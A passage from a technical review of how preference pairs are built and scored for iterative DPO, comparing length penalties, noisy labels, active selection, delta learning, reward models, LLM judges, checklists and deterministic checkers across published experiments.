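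Nobody knows the right $\lambda$ in practice. Chen and colleagues set theirs so that chosen and rejected answers had nearly equal lengths on average. That target is right only if length and quality are unrelated. If better answers tend to be longer, equalizing lengths also penalizes some of the quality. This loses about 5% of the quality gap when the correlation between length and quality is 0.3, and 20% when it is 0.6.

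If the builder computes the standard deviation of length separately for each prompt, candidates of 200, 202 and 204 tokens get the same penalties as candidates of 200, 400 and 600. Using one standard deviation for the whole round avoids this.

The length-regularized loss that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024 leaves the pairs alone and changes how strongly the policy trains on them:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)] + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

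The lengths are fixed once the pair exists, so the added term has no gradient of its own. It changes the weight on the pair, so the policy learns less from pairs whose chosen answer is longer. With their setting of $\alpha = 0.02$, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts the round with a weight of 0.12 instead of 0.5, and a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter starts with 0.88.

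They applied no penalty in the first round, because the policy's answers hadn't yet grown longer than those of leading models. After three rounds, answers averaged 2,045 characters with the penalty and about 5,600 without it. The penalty also raised the length-controlled win rate by 5 points and the MT-Bench score from 6.41 to 7.02 out of 10. On Arena-Hard, it raised the result from 18.1% to 20.7%, but one pass of ordinary DPO had reached 22.1%, so the later rounds didn't help on those harder queries, with or without the penalty.

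The loss depends on the absolute difference in token count, which makes $\alpha$ hard to carry over to another task. A chosen answer 300 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.002, so the pair has almost no effect on the policy, however much better that answer is. For a policy that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning, $\alpha = 0.02$ would give almost no weight to a large share of the pairs and almost full weight to most of the others. Liu and colleagues also point out that length and verbosity are different. An answer may be long because the question needs it.

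Dropping pairs of very unequal length, as the LLM-jp-4 recipe does, requires no estimate of the length bias. It limits the length difference within each pair but not its direction. If the judge always prefers the longer answer, and that answer is always 1.4 times as long, the filter keeps every pair. Qian's essay experiment shows the danger. The policy's answers collapsed in length even though the essays in each pair were similarly long.

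The filter also removes prompts whose best and worst responses differ in length for good reason, such as a brief refusal and a long harmful reply. A builder can save some of these prompts by picking the pair with the widest score gap among those within the length limit, instead of pairing the best and worst responses first and discarding the pair if it exceeds the limit.

### How DPO responds to wrong labels

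Some pairs will be in the wrong order however carefully the builder selects them. If the errors are random, they mostly weaken the training. At the start of a round every pair has the same weight, so flipping a random share $\varepsilon$ of the labels shrinks the average update to $1 - 2\varepsilon$ of the size it would have without errors. With 20% flipped, the update keeps its direction and 60% of its size. The errors do more harm later in the round, because the flipped pairs keep their high weights while the other pairs lose weight as the policy learns them.

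Scorers seldom make random errors. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studies the more realistic case of non-random errors. In its main experiment on GSM8K, a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter policy. The smaller model wrote the solutions for the policy's initial fine-tuning, and a classifier built from that same model then labelled the pairs for several rounds of DPO.

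The policy's accuracy was 35.9% after one round and fell to 35.2%, 34.6% and 34.1% over the next three rounds. DPO did improve the policy when an oracle always picked the better answer, so the problem was the labels rather than the loop.

The best $\beta$ also depended on the labels. With the oracle's labels, a small $\beta$ worked best because it lets the policy move far from its starting point. With the classifier's labels, a small $\beta$ made the policy worse, and only a narrow range of large values gave any gain. With a large $\beta$, the weight on a correctly fitted pair falls after a much smaller change in the policy, which limits both the damage from bad labels and the benefit from good ones.

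Filtering by confidence helped. Training on the 15% of comparisons the classifier was most confident about gave 36% after one round, compared with 32% for training on all of them. Part of this difference may come from training less, since the full set was almost seven times as large. The declining results above include the filter, so filtering delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

Ye and colleagues also tried three losses designed to tolerate noisy preferences. One of them, cDPO, has the same form as CREAM's loss but assumes a fixed share of flipped labels.

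| Loss | Round 1 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 34.1% |
| IPO | 36.0% | 34.6% |
| cDPO | 35.9% | 35.3% |
| rDPO | 35.7% | 33.9% |

The best of them slowed the decline by about a point. Ye and colleagues attribute the small effect to cDPO and rDPO assuming that every label is equally likely to be flipped, when a weak classifier gets the same sorts of problem wrong every time. Ye and colleagues got better results by using the same kind of comparison to replace bad solutions in the fine-tuning data and then retraining from scratch, which reached 37.9% after four rounds.

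This is a hard test for DPO because the policy had learned to imitate the small model's mistakes, and a closely related model then judged its answers. The scorer was therefore likely to approve of the errors that needed correcting. In a second experiment, people compared answers to general instructions in under a minute each. The results were more like those from reliable labels, with DPO improving the policy before levelling off. Keeping only the 30% of comparisons the annotators were most confident about gave the best results.

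### Choosing pairs before scoring them

The rules so far select pairs after scoring. When every comparison costs money, a team might prefer to choose which pairs to score beforehand. This is called active selection, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* compared one version of it with random selection in online DPO.

The active method selected prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its answers. Among those prompts, it picked the pairs with the largest gap in the policy's implicit reward. Both methods could use the same number of labels. The policies had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and the scorers ranged from a weak reward model to models of the GPT-5 family.

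Active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random selection. For Qwen3-1.7B, the two methods did not differ significantly with a strong reward model as the scorer, and active selection did worse with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Each cycle of labelling and updating also took about 20 times as long with active selection. Its only clear benefit was more stable training for Gemma-2B, a fragile policy that sometimes lost general ability under random selection.

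The researchers suggest that answers sampled from the current policy are already informative enough for random selection to work well. Choosing pairs with a large gap in implicit reward may also have played a part, because the policy already strongly favours one answer in such pairs, and a label that agrees with it produces only a small update. Other active selection methods might do better, and so might larger policies. On this evidence, though, a team with a limited labelling budget should pick pairs at random and spend the time it saves on more labels.

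### Pairs without a scorer

Geng and colleagues remove the scorer altogether. They have two models answer each prompt and always mark the stronger model's answer as chosen. They hypothesize that DPO learns from the difference between the two answers, so neither has to be as good as what the policy can already write. They call this delta learning.

They tested it on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had received supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The chosen answers came from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was about as capable as the Tülu model, and the rejected ones came from the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The standard preference data for the Tülu model contains answers from much larger models, graded by GPT-4o for about \$10,000.

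| Training data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Standard data, graded by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

Even the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 11 points below the policy, supplied useful chosen answers. But fine-tuning the policy directly on answers from weaker models made it worse. The best pairing also worked on a second policy, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which scored 55.0 when trained on those pairs and 54.8 when trained on its standard preference data.

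Labelling by model size is crude because the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer. GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based labels on 80.5% of the pairs. On this dataset, however, relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o did not improve the average, which was 62.9 compared with 63.4 from size alone.

This seems to contradict the results of Ye and colleagues, where wrong labels stopped DPO from helping. A theorem in Geng and colleagues' work suggests how both can be true. It concerns a much simpler learner, a logistic regression trained to prefer one teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's. Training improves the student if

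$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, e > 0$$

together with conditions on the dimension and the length of training. Here $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ measure how closely the stronger teacher, the weaker teacher and the student match the truth, with 1 as a perfect match. The term $e$ measures how far the difference between the teachers points towards the student's existing errors. In high dimensions, unrelated errors hardly overlap, so $e$ is close to zero and any gap between the teachers helps. Ye and colleagues' policy had learned its errors from a relative of its scorer, which is the situation in which $e$ would be large. A logistic regression can't settle what happens in a language model, but the comparison supports the earlier advice to avoid a scorer that shares the policy's mistakes.

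The score gap between the two answers also has to be large enough. Across all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training made the policy worse when answers from the 72-billion-parameter model were chosen over those from the 32-billion or 14-billion model. In both of these pairings, the rejected answers were far better than the policy's own, and training made both the chosen and the rejected answers less probable.

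In an iterative loop, delta learning's two fixed outside models write the same answers every round, however much the policy changes, a drawback that these single-round experiments don't test. The policy can instead write the chosen answers itself, with a smaller model writing the rejected ones, but the gain was then much smaller. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 63.9 to 64.3 on a set of eight benchmarks when it was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, and fell to 63.2 when the labels were reversed. Delta learning therefore looks most useful for a first round, before a team has a scorer it trusts, and as a simple baseline that any scorer should beat.

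## Experiments that change only the scorer

A fair comparison of scorers uses the same starting policy, prompts, candidates, loss and pair-filtering rule for every scorer. An evaluator unrelated to any of the scorers then grades the trained policies. Frick and colleagues' comparison of nine reward models comes close to this, because every reward model ranked the same candidates and human voters compared the resulting policies. But it included no LLM judges or deterministic checkers.

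Some of these conditions are hard to meet in an iterative loop. After the first round, each scorer has produced a different policy, which generates different candidates, so later rounds compare whole training loops rather than the scorers alone. Filters and length penalties also act on the scores, so a setting that suits one scorer may not suit another. Results also vary between runs, so if each scorer is run only once, a gap between them may be due to chance.

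### Five scorers with one policy

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compares reward models with LLM judges in a single round of DPO. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each prompt from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. Five scorers then decided which answer was better:

- Skywork-27B is a reward model with 27 billion parameters that ranked fourth on RewardBench in July 2025.
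- ArmoRM is a reward model with 8 billion parameters that ranked 24th.
- The single-rubric judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, graded each answer as a whole from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged 25 sampled grades.
- For UltraFeedback-style grades, the same judge graded each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty, and the researchers averaged the four.
- For checklists, the same judge graded each answer from 0 to 100 on every item of a list written for that prompt, again 25 times. If a short program could test an item exactly, the researchers averaged its verdict (0 or 100) with the judge's grade. An answer's score was the average over all items, weighted by importance.

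To write a checklist, the 72-billion-parameter model first read answers of varying quality from four smaller Qwen models. It then wrote weighted yes-or-no questions covering the ways an answer could fail. Every checklist also included a fixed question about whether the answer addressed the request directly and in a suitable tone. The researchers added this question because early policies sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself.

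With only two candidates per prompt, the scorer ranked each pair and determined which pairs stayed in the training data, because the researchers kept only the 40% with the widest score gaps.

| Scorer | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 36.2 | 42.8 |
| Skywork-27B | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 41.5 | 50.3 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 38.1 | 46.4 |
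| Single-rubric judge | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 33.4 | 44.4 |
| UltraFeedback-style grades | 74.6 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 38.7 | 47.9 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 37.1 | 48.4 |

InFoBench splits each instruction into separate requirements and measures the share that an answer meets. The FollowBench column gives the share of prompts on which the policy satisfied every constraint. The AlpacaEval figures control for length and the Arena-Hard figures for style.

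Checklists were the only scorer that improved the policy on all five benchmarks. Skywork-27B produced the largest gains on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which test general requests, but lowered scores on IFEval and FollowBench. The single-rubric judge had the worst result on AlpacaEval and left the policy below its starting point on four of the five benchmarks. Three of the scorers used the same 72-billion-parameter model, so how a team questions a judge can matter a great deal.

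Skywork-27B's drop on IFEval came mostly from the strict version of the test. The share of prompts with every instruction satisfied fell from 72.5% to 68.0% on the strict measure but rose from 75.0% to 75.8% on the loose one, which cleans up an answer slightly before checking it. The policy had probably learned to add some formatting or an opening line that failed the strict check. On FollowBench, the largest drop was on the easiest prompts, those with a single constraint, where the success rate fell from 87.4% to 79.6%. On prompts with five constraints, it rose from 54.4% to 56.5%.

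The published FollowBench average for UltraFeedback-style grades in the table, 72.6, is doubtful because the results for the five difficulty levels average 70.1. The results for the three hardest levels are also identical to those of the single-rubric judge, so one of the two rows may contain a copying error.

The experiment kept the policy, prompts and loss the same but used different filters. For reward models, the researchers kept the pairs with the widest gap in total score, and for checklists, those with the widest gap on any one item. When they filtered the checklist pairs by total score instead, the results hardly changed until they discarded the vast majority of pairs, so the filter probably explains little of the difference between the scorers. The UltraFeedback-style run also used a lower final learning rate, which made that baseline slightly stronger.

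The evaluators are a larger concern. InFoBench may favour the checklist scorer because it grades answers against a list of requirements, much as that scorer does. A program grades IFEval, so no scorer could gain there by matching a judge's preferences.

The researchers report no repeated runs and mention moderate variance between their models on IFEval, where checklists gained only 1.3 points. On AlpacaEval, a win rate near 37% on 805 questions has a standard error of about 1.7 points if each question counts as a win or a loss. Skywork-27B's gain of 5.3 points is therefore probably real, but the checklists' gain of 0.9 could easily be noise.

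### Which parts of the checklist helped

The trained policy did worse on IFEval and FollowBench when the model wrote the checklists from the instruction alone, without any answers. It scored 76.9 and 72.8, compared with 78.6 and 75.3 for the full method. Its IFEval score was also slightly lower than before training. The InFoBench score hardly changed (84.3 compared with 84.1).

Another ablation comes close to comparing a checker with a judge on the same prompts. The researchers scored the checklists with programs only, with the judge only, and with both. The table shows the share of FollowBench prompts for which the response satisfied every constraint, by constraint type.

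| Checklist scored by | Format | Style | Situation | Content | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 60.0 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 60.0 | 71.4 |
| Programs only | 62.7 | 90.7 | 81.8 | 59.2 | 73.6 |
| Judge only | 68.7 | 91.3 | 80.0 | 55.2 | 73.8 |
| Both | 64.0 | 90.7 | 80.0 | 66.4 | 75.3 |

Programs and the judge did equally well on average. Surprisingly, the judge did better on format, which programs should check more reliably. But the programs covered few items, because the model was instructed to write code only when it was certain of an exact test, with a suggested rate of declining of 95%. The categories are also small. The percentages are consistent with a total of 125 content prompts. If that is the total, even the 11-point gap between the judge alone and both together is less than two standard errors.

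Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning scored higher on all three benchmarks when trained without the programs. Its FollowBench score rose from 38.8 to 51.7 with the full method and to 55.3 without the programs. On Arena-Hard, it scored 24.1 before training, 21.6 with the programs and 27.1 without them. On AlpacaEval, the corresponding scores were 9.4, 10.5 and 13.9.

An example from the training data suggests a reason. One prompt asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?", and the policy wrote one correct translation and one jumble of words and symbols from several languages. The program checked only whether the text was in Spanish, so it passed both. The judge, grading against the checklist, scored the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0. A base model probably writes many more incoherent answers than an instruction-tuned one, so a program that passes them would do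 more damage in training the base model.

The single-rubric judge gave both answers in the same example 100, which helps explain its poor result. Skywork-27B shows the opposite fault in a second example, where the request was to write a sentence with the word "dense". It scored two equally good sentences 33.1 and 8.0, and a filter that keeps pairs with wide score gaps could let such a pair into training. The researchers picked these examples, so they don't show how common either fault is.

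As in the reward-model experiments, benchmark accuracy was a poor guide to the value of the pairs. Judged by RewardBench alone, checklists would have looked like a bad choice. They agreed with its labels less often than ArmoRM did on chat (90.0% vs. 96.9%), safety (71.4% vs. 90.5%) and reasoning (88.5% vs. 97.3%), and more often only on hard chat (80.7% vs. 76.8%). Skywork-27B beat them on hard chat, safety and reasoning.

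### Checklists against trained rubric models

Later work replaces the prompted checklist writer with a trained one. *OpenRubrics* (2025) trains Rubric-RM to write criteria, using examples in which a larger model contrasted a preferred answer with a rejected one. A pairwise judge then applies the criteria. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) introduces a similar scorer, Rubric-ARM, and adds iterative DPO runs from the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct policy.

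| Scorer | IFEval, one round | IFEval, iterative | InFoBench, one round | InFoBench, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklists | 78.6 | 79.5 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| Rubric-RM | 79.5 | 79.4 | 83.0 | 83.3 |
| Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 80.8 | 83.7 | 85.0 |

Iterating changed the scores by at most 1.3 points, and Rubric-ARM still ranked first on both benchmarks. However, many of the one-round figures come from earlier papers, so the comparison is not fully controlled.

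InFoBench scores for the same policy can differ by more than two points between evaluations. The published checklist policy originally scored 84.1, but *OpenRubrics* reports 81.5 from its own evaluation. The same policy before DPO has published scores of 78.1 and 76.0. The gain from checklists is about the same within each set of figures (6.0 and 5.5 points), but comparing a score from one set with a score from the other could reverse the order of two scorers.

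*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) tests a scorer that combines a rubric, a pointwise judge and a Python interpreter. The scorer writes the rubric from the instruction alone, and the judge can run code to count words or search for forbidden terms. The 4-billion-parameter scorer produced better policies on average than 8-billion-parameter pairwise rubric models, under both DPO and GRPO. The advantage was clearest on instruction following. The scorer differs from the pairwise models in several ways, so the result doesn't show whether code execution, pointwise judging or the source of the rubric made the difference.

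In the GRPO runs, training with the most accurate pairwise rubric model produced a policy that wrote in its answers that it had followed the instructions. IFEval gives no credit for such statements, and the policy scored lower on it than the model did before training.

### Adding checks to a reward model

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, ran a cleaner comparison, though it adds checks to a reward model instead of replacing it. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter model called Zephyr that had received only supervised fine-tuning, wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts. One run used ArmoRM alone to pick the best and worst answers. The other used ArmoRM's score plus the results of two kinds of check:

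1. A language model read the prompt and decided which checks applied.
2. For constraints such as length or required keywords, a coding model wrote a Python test for each one, and the share of tests passed counted towards the score.
3. For factual claims, Llama-3-8B-Instruct identified where two answers disagreed and assessed the claims from its own knowledge.

| Benchmark | Before DPO | ArmoRM | ArmoRM with checks |
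|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 43.3 | 52.7 | 58.2 |
| CELLO (complex instructions) | 51.5 | 58.1 | 65.7 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 54.8 | 51.6 | 55.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 39.5 | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.1 |

The two runs shared the policy, prompts, loss and pairing rule, and neither filtered pairs by margin. The clearest gains came on benchmarks with checkable answers, while the LLM-judged MT-Bench score barely moved. Training with ArmoRM alone lowered the policy's accuracy on TriviaQA, and adding the checks reversed the drop. Both checks were added together, so their effects can't be separated. Each scorer had only one round and one reported run.

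The advantage almost disappeared when Peng and colleagues used the answers from other models in UltraFeedback instead of the policy's own. IFEval was 58.6 with ArmoRM and 59.4 with the added checks, while CELLO was 60.8 and 60.1, respectively. The number of answers per prompt also fell from eight to four, so the source of the answers may not be the only reason. The choice of scorer made much more difference with the policy's own answers, which are what an iterative loop uses.

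### A checker against a reward model on the same problems

In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison of a checker with a reward model. They trained the base Llama-3-8B model for two rounds on GSM8K problems, using Pang and colleagues' loss, which combines DPO with a chosen-answer term.

The first version used a checker to compare final answers with the references, and paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. The second paired the solutions that ArmoRM scored highest and lowest. The third chose a solution whose final answer was the most common among the policy's samples and rejected one whose answer was the least common, so it needed neither references nor a reward model.

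| Scorer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 1, majority of 8 | Round 2, majority of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 61.4% | 64.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| ArmoRM | 48.7% | 50.1% | 70.0% | 61.3% |
| Most common answer | 61.0% | 63.9% | 71.5% | 71.1% |

The first two columns give the accuracy of a single answer, which was 41.2% before training. The last two give the accuracy of the most common answer among eight samples, which started at 51.8%.

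On single answers, the checker beat the reward model, ArmoRM, by about 13 points after the first round and 14 after the second. ArmoRM should have had an advantage on this task, because its training data included the GSM8K training set. It also supplied pairs for more problems in the first round (5,500, compared with 4,400 for the checker), so the amount of data doesn't explain the gap.

Poor reasoning may not account for the whole gap. With voting over eight samples, the checker's lead after the first round shrank from 13 points to 3, so the policy trained with ArmoRM could often find the right answer but failed to give it in a single attempt. One possible reason is that a base model doesn't reliably state its final answer in the form an answer matcher expects. Training with a checker teaches that form along with correctness, while voting can make up for a few unreadable answers. After the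 second round, however, the checker led by 11 points even with voting, so format alone doesn't explain the gap.

The result also varies with the dataset. On MATH, which is harder, the policy solved 14.5% of problems before training and about 19.7% after two rounds with the most-common-answer scorer. That was 1.6 points better than with ArmoRM and within a point of the result with the checker, so the checker's lead over ArmoRM was less than 3 points.

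The most-common-answer scorer nearly matched the checker on both datasets, but its runs also differed in other ways. Prasad and colleagues gave more weight to pairs with a larger difference in votes, and in the second round a model had written most of the problems. The comparison between the checker and ArmoRM comes closer to changing only the scorer, though the two used different pairing rules and kept different problems.

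No published DPO experiment appears to compare a deterministic checker with an LLM judge on the same checkable prompts while holding everything else fixed. The closest is the FollowBench ablation in the checklist study, but it ran only one round and used programs for only some of the items. Huang and colleagues tested a model-based verifier on checkable problems in their GRPO runs, but mainly as an addition to the checker.

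### A small reward model against a 70-billion-parameter judge

*Thinking LLMs* (2024) compares a reward model with a pairwise judge over four rounds. Its models are now old, but few published comparisons run for that many rounds. The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained either to answer directly or to write private thoughts first. In each round it generated eight answers to each of 5,000 new prompts, and the scorers received only the final answers.

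The two scorers were ArmoRM and Self-Taught Evaluator, a judge built on Llama-3-70B-Instruct that writes out its reasoning before naming a winner. The judge is almost nine times ArmoRM's size. It compared all pairs in both orders, and an Elo-style fit ranked the answers from those comparisons. The table shows the runs that used the same machine-written prompts.

| Policy and scorer | AlpacaEval, round 1 | AlpacaEval, round 4 | Arena-Hard, round 1 | Arena-Hard, round 4 |
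|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, ArmoRM | 35.3 | 48.1 | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Direct, 70B judge | 34.8 | 42.6 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Thinking, ArmoRM | 33.8 | 51.1 | 25.7 | 30.1 |
| Thinking, 70B judge | 32.0 | 46.8 | 24.0 | 24.3 |

After one round, in which both scorers ranked answers from the same starting policy, the direct versions were half a point apart on AlpacaEval. After four rounds, ArmoRM led by 5.5 points, a gap that a one-round experiment would not have shown.

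On Arena-Hard, the direct policy did better with the 70-billion-parameter judge in every round. The paper's claim that ArmoRM gave better results on both benchmarks therefore holds only for the thinking policy. A difference of 2.8 points is within noise for 500 queries, so this result is weak evidence that the judge is better. Still, ArmoRM's lead on AlpacaEval can't be taken as a general advantage.

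The runs also differed in length penalty. Each used the smallest penalty that kept chosen answers no longer than rejected ones on average, and this was larger for Self-Taught Evaluator than for ArmoRM. This is fairer than giving both the same penalty, but the larger one may have removed more of the judge's information about quality. The AlpacaEval figures control for length and the Arena-Hard figures don't, which may partly explain why the two benchmarks disagree.

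GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, so the scorer whose preferences were closer to GPT-4's had an advantage. The paper also reports no repeated runs. The safest conclusion is that a much larger judge gave no consistent benefit despite costing much more.

The direct policy trained with the 70-billion-parameter judge got worse at mathematics, which neither benchmark showed. After four rounds, its GSM8K accuracy had fallen slightly, from 79.2% to 77.6%, but when the prompt asked for the number alone, it fell from 69.7% to 51.3%. Only 2.2% of the training prompts concerned mathematics. There is no matching result for the direct policy trained with ArmoRM, so the loss can't be attributed to the judge.

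### Repeating each run three times

*Random Is Hard to Beat* mainly compares ways of selecting pairs, but it also shows how unreliable a single run can be. The researchers trained three small policies with online DPO and several scorers, using three random seeds for most settings. The win rates can't be compared across scorers, because the scorer that supplied a policy's training labels also graded that policy.

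Those win rates can be badly misleading. In one run, Gemma-2B trained with Beaver-7B, a reward model for safety. Gemma-2B's answers averaged 206 characters at the start, but by step 500 it returned an empty string for all 16 sampled prompts. Beaver-7B's scores still gave the trained policy a win rate above 70% against the starting one.

A better basis for comparison is the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, which no scorer grades. The table compares an old, weak reward model built on DeBERTa with the much stronger Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. It gives the mean change in points and the standard deviation over three seeds, with randomly selected pairs.

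| Policy | DeBERTa, harmlessness prompts | Skywork-V2, harmlessness prompts | DeBERTa, UltraFeedback prompts | Skywork-V2, UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −11.5 ± 16.0 | +0.2 ± 0.1 | +1.1 ± 0.6 | −10.4 ± 17.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −5.3 ± 1.5 | +1.2 ± 0.1 | +0.9 ± 0.5 | −9.4 ± 15.8 |
| Gemma-2B | −12.4 ± 14.1 | +0.3 ± 0.6 | +1.2 ± 0.7 | −9.6 ± 17.1 |

On harmlessness prompts, the stronger reward model preserved the policies' general ability and the weaker one damaged it. On UltraFeedback prompts, the order reversed for all three policies. A scorer that preserves general ability on one set of prompts may therefore damage it on another.

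The large standard deviations suggest that runs occasionally collapse. If two of three runs lose nothing and the third loses 30 points, the mean is −10 and the standard deviation is 17, close to several entries in the table. A team that ran each scorer once would have a two-in-three chance of missing such a collapse. If it did see the collapse, it could wrongly conclude that the scorer was always worse.

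GPT-5-mini looked stable as a judge on the harmlessness prompts, with average changes of +0.1 to +0.5 points and little variation between seeds. But the training configuration for GPT-5 judges used one-fifth the learning rate used for reward models, which could by itself have prevented a collapse.

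## Using different scorers for different prompts

Most training sets mix mathematics, code, exact format requests and open-ended questions, and no single scorer handles them all well. A team can combine scorers in three ways. Routing sends each prompt to the one scorer that suits it. Gating runs a checker on every candidate, then has a reward model or judge rank only those that pass. Averaging ranks candidates by the weighted or unweighted average of several scorers' scores.

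### One prompt through all three

Suppose the request for a condolence note now ends with "in no more than 60 words". A program can count the words, but only a reward model or a judge can assess the note's warmth. The lengths and scores below are invented. A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0.

| Note | Words | Checker | Reward model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brief and warm | 48 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.20 |
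| B: longer, offers practical help | 95 | 0 | 2.9 | 1.45 |
| C: eloquent but formal | 59 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| D: stock phrases | 31 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.20 |

Routing fails for this prompt because neither scorer handles it well. The reward model would label B as chosen and D as rejected, which would train the policy to ignore the limit. The checker would label B as rejected and pick the chosen answer at random from the other three, so a third of the time the pair would train the policy to prefer stock phrases.

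With gating, B cannot be the chosen answer, and the reward model picks A from the notes that pass. The builder must also pick a rejected answer. If it picks D, the pair trains the model to be warm but not to keep to the limit, because both notes meet it. If it picks B, the pair trains the model to keep to the limit but also discourages it from offering practical help. Using both pairs covers both requirements.

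Averaging ranks B first, even though it fails the word count, because its 1.5-point lead over A on the reward model outweighs the 1 point it loses on the check. A failing answer wins whenever its lead in reward is larger than the check's weight relative to the reward. Doubling that weight would put A first, but a failing answer with a lead of 2.5 would still win. A weight larger than any possible lead would prevent this, but that would be the same as ranking every pass above every fail.

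Averaging also makes the scale of the scores matter again. With a reward model alone, multiplying every score by a hundred changes nothing in DPO, but in an average it would make the reward model far outweigh the checker. Dividing each scorer's results by their standard deviation within the prompt puts them on one scale, but the penalty for breaking the limit then depends on how many other candidates broke it. Among eight candidates, a pass is worth 2 standard deviations more than a fail if four candidates pass, and about 3 if seven do.

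Averaging makes more sense than gating when the check is unreliable or the requirement is soft, as in the checklist study, which averaged programs' verdicts with a judge's grades. With a gate, if the program wrongly fails the best note, that note cannot be chosen and may become the rejected answer.

A strict gate can also leave few candidates to rank. If the policy passes a check 10% of the time, eight candidates include both a pass and a fail on 57% of prompts, but two or more passes on only 19%. A builder that ranks only passing answers against each other would therefore lose most of the hard prompts.

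Adding constraints to a prompt makes passing answers even rarer. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) built DPO pairs from prompts with up to five constraints, using answers from five models. The chosen answer had to satisfy every constraint and the rejected one had to break at least one, which gave pairs for 31,751 prompts. If all five models broke a constraint on a prompt, that prompt could not give a pair. According to the paper, one advantage of reinforcement learning is that it gets a signal from both easy and hard prompts.

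### A checker for mathematics and a reward model for chat

Routing prompts to different scorers fits DPO well because each pair holds two answers to the same prompt, so scores from different scorers are never compared. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this with online DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Math-Verify scored answers to NuminaMath problems, which come with reference answers, and the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored answers to WildChat prompts.

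Before training, NuminaMath was filtered to remove proofs, which an answer matcher can't easily check; multiple-choice questions, which encourage guessing; and synthetic problems, whose reference answers may be wrong. About 261,000 problems remained.

One run trained on mathematics alone and another on chat alone. A third mixed both in every batch. It used twice as many mathematics prompts (100,000) as chat prompts (50,000) because roughly half of the mathematics prompts produced no pair. Two more runs started from a policy already trained on one kind of prompt and continued with 100,000 prompts of the other kind. GPT-4o judged the two chat benchmarks, and the AlpacaEval figures control for length.

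| Training | MATH500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only, checker | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only, reward model | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |

Training on chat alone lowered the policy's MATH500 score by 12 points. The mixture kept nearly all of the gain from the checker, scoring 57.3 against 58.7, a difference within the standard error. It also scored higher than chat-only training on both chat benchmarks. Its 2.8-point lead on AlpacaEval could be noise, but its 6.7-point lead on Arena-Hard is outside the error intervals. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the checker helped because both benchmarks contain some mathematics and code.

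The order made a large difference when one scorer followed the other. Chat training after mathematics erased the gain in mathematics and left the policy 14 points below its starting level on MATH500. When chat came first, it lowered MATH500 to 35.0, but mathematics training then raised it to 54.7, above its starting level. That second stage also raised the AlpacaEval score from 62.8 to 71.9 without any further chat prompts. A team that has to train in stages and cares about both skills would do better to train on chat first.

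The highest AlpacaEval score, 78.8, came from the run that trained on chat last. That run used 100,000 chat prompts, while the chat-only run repeated 1,000 prompts over 1,500 steps. The extra data may explain much of the difference, so the result doesn't show that learning mathematics first makes a policy better at chat.

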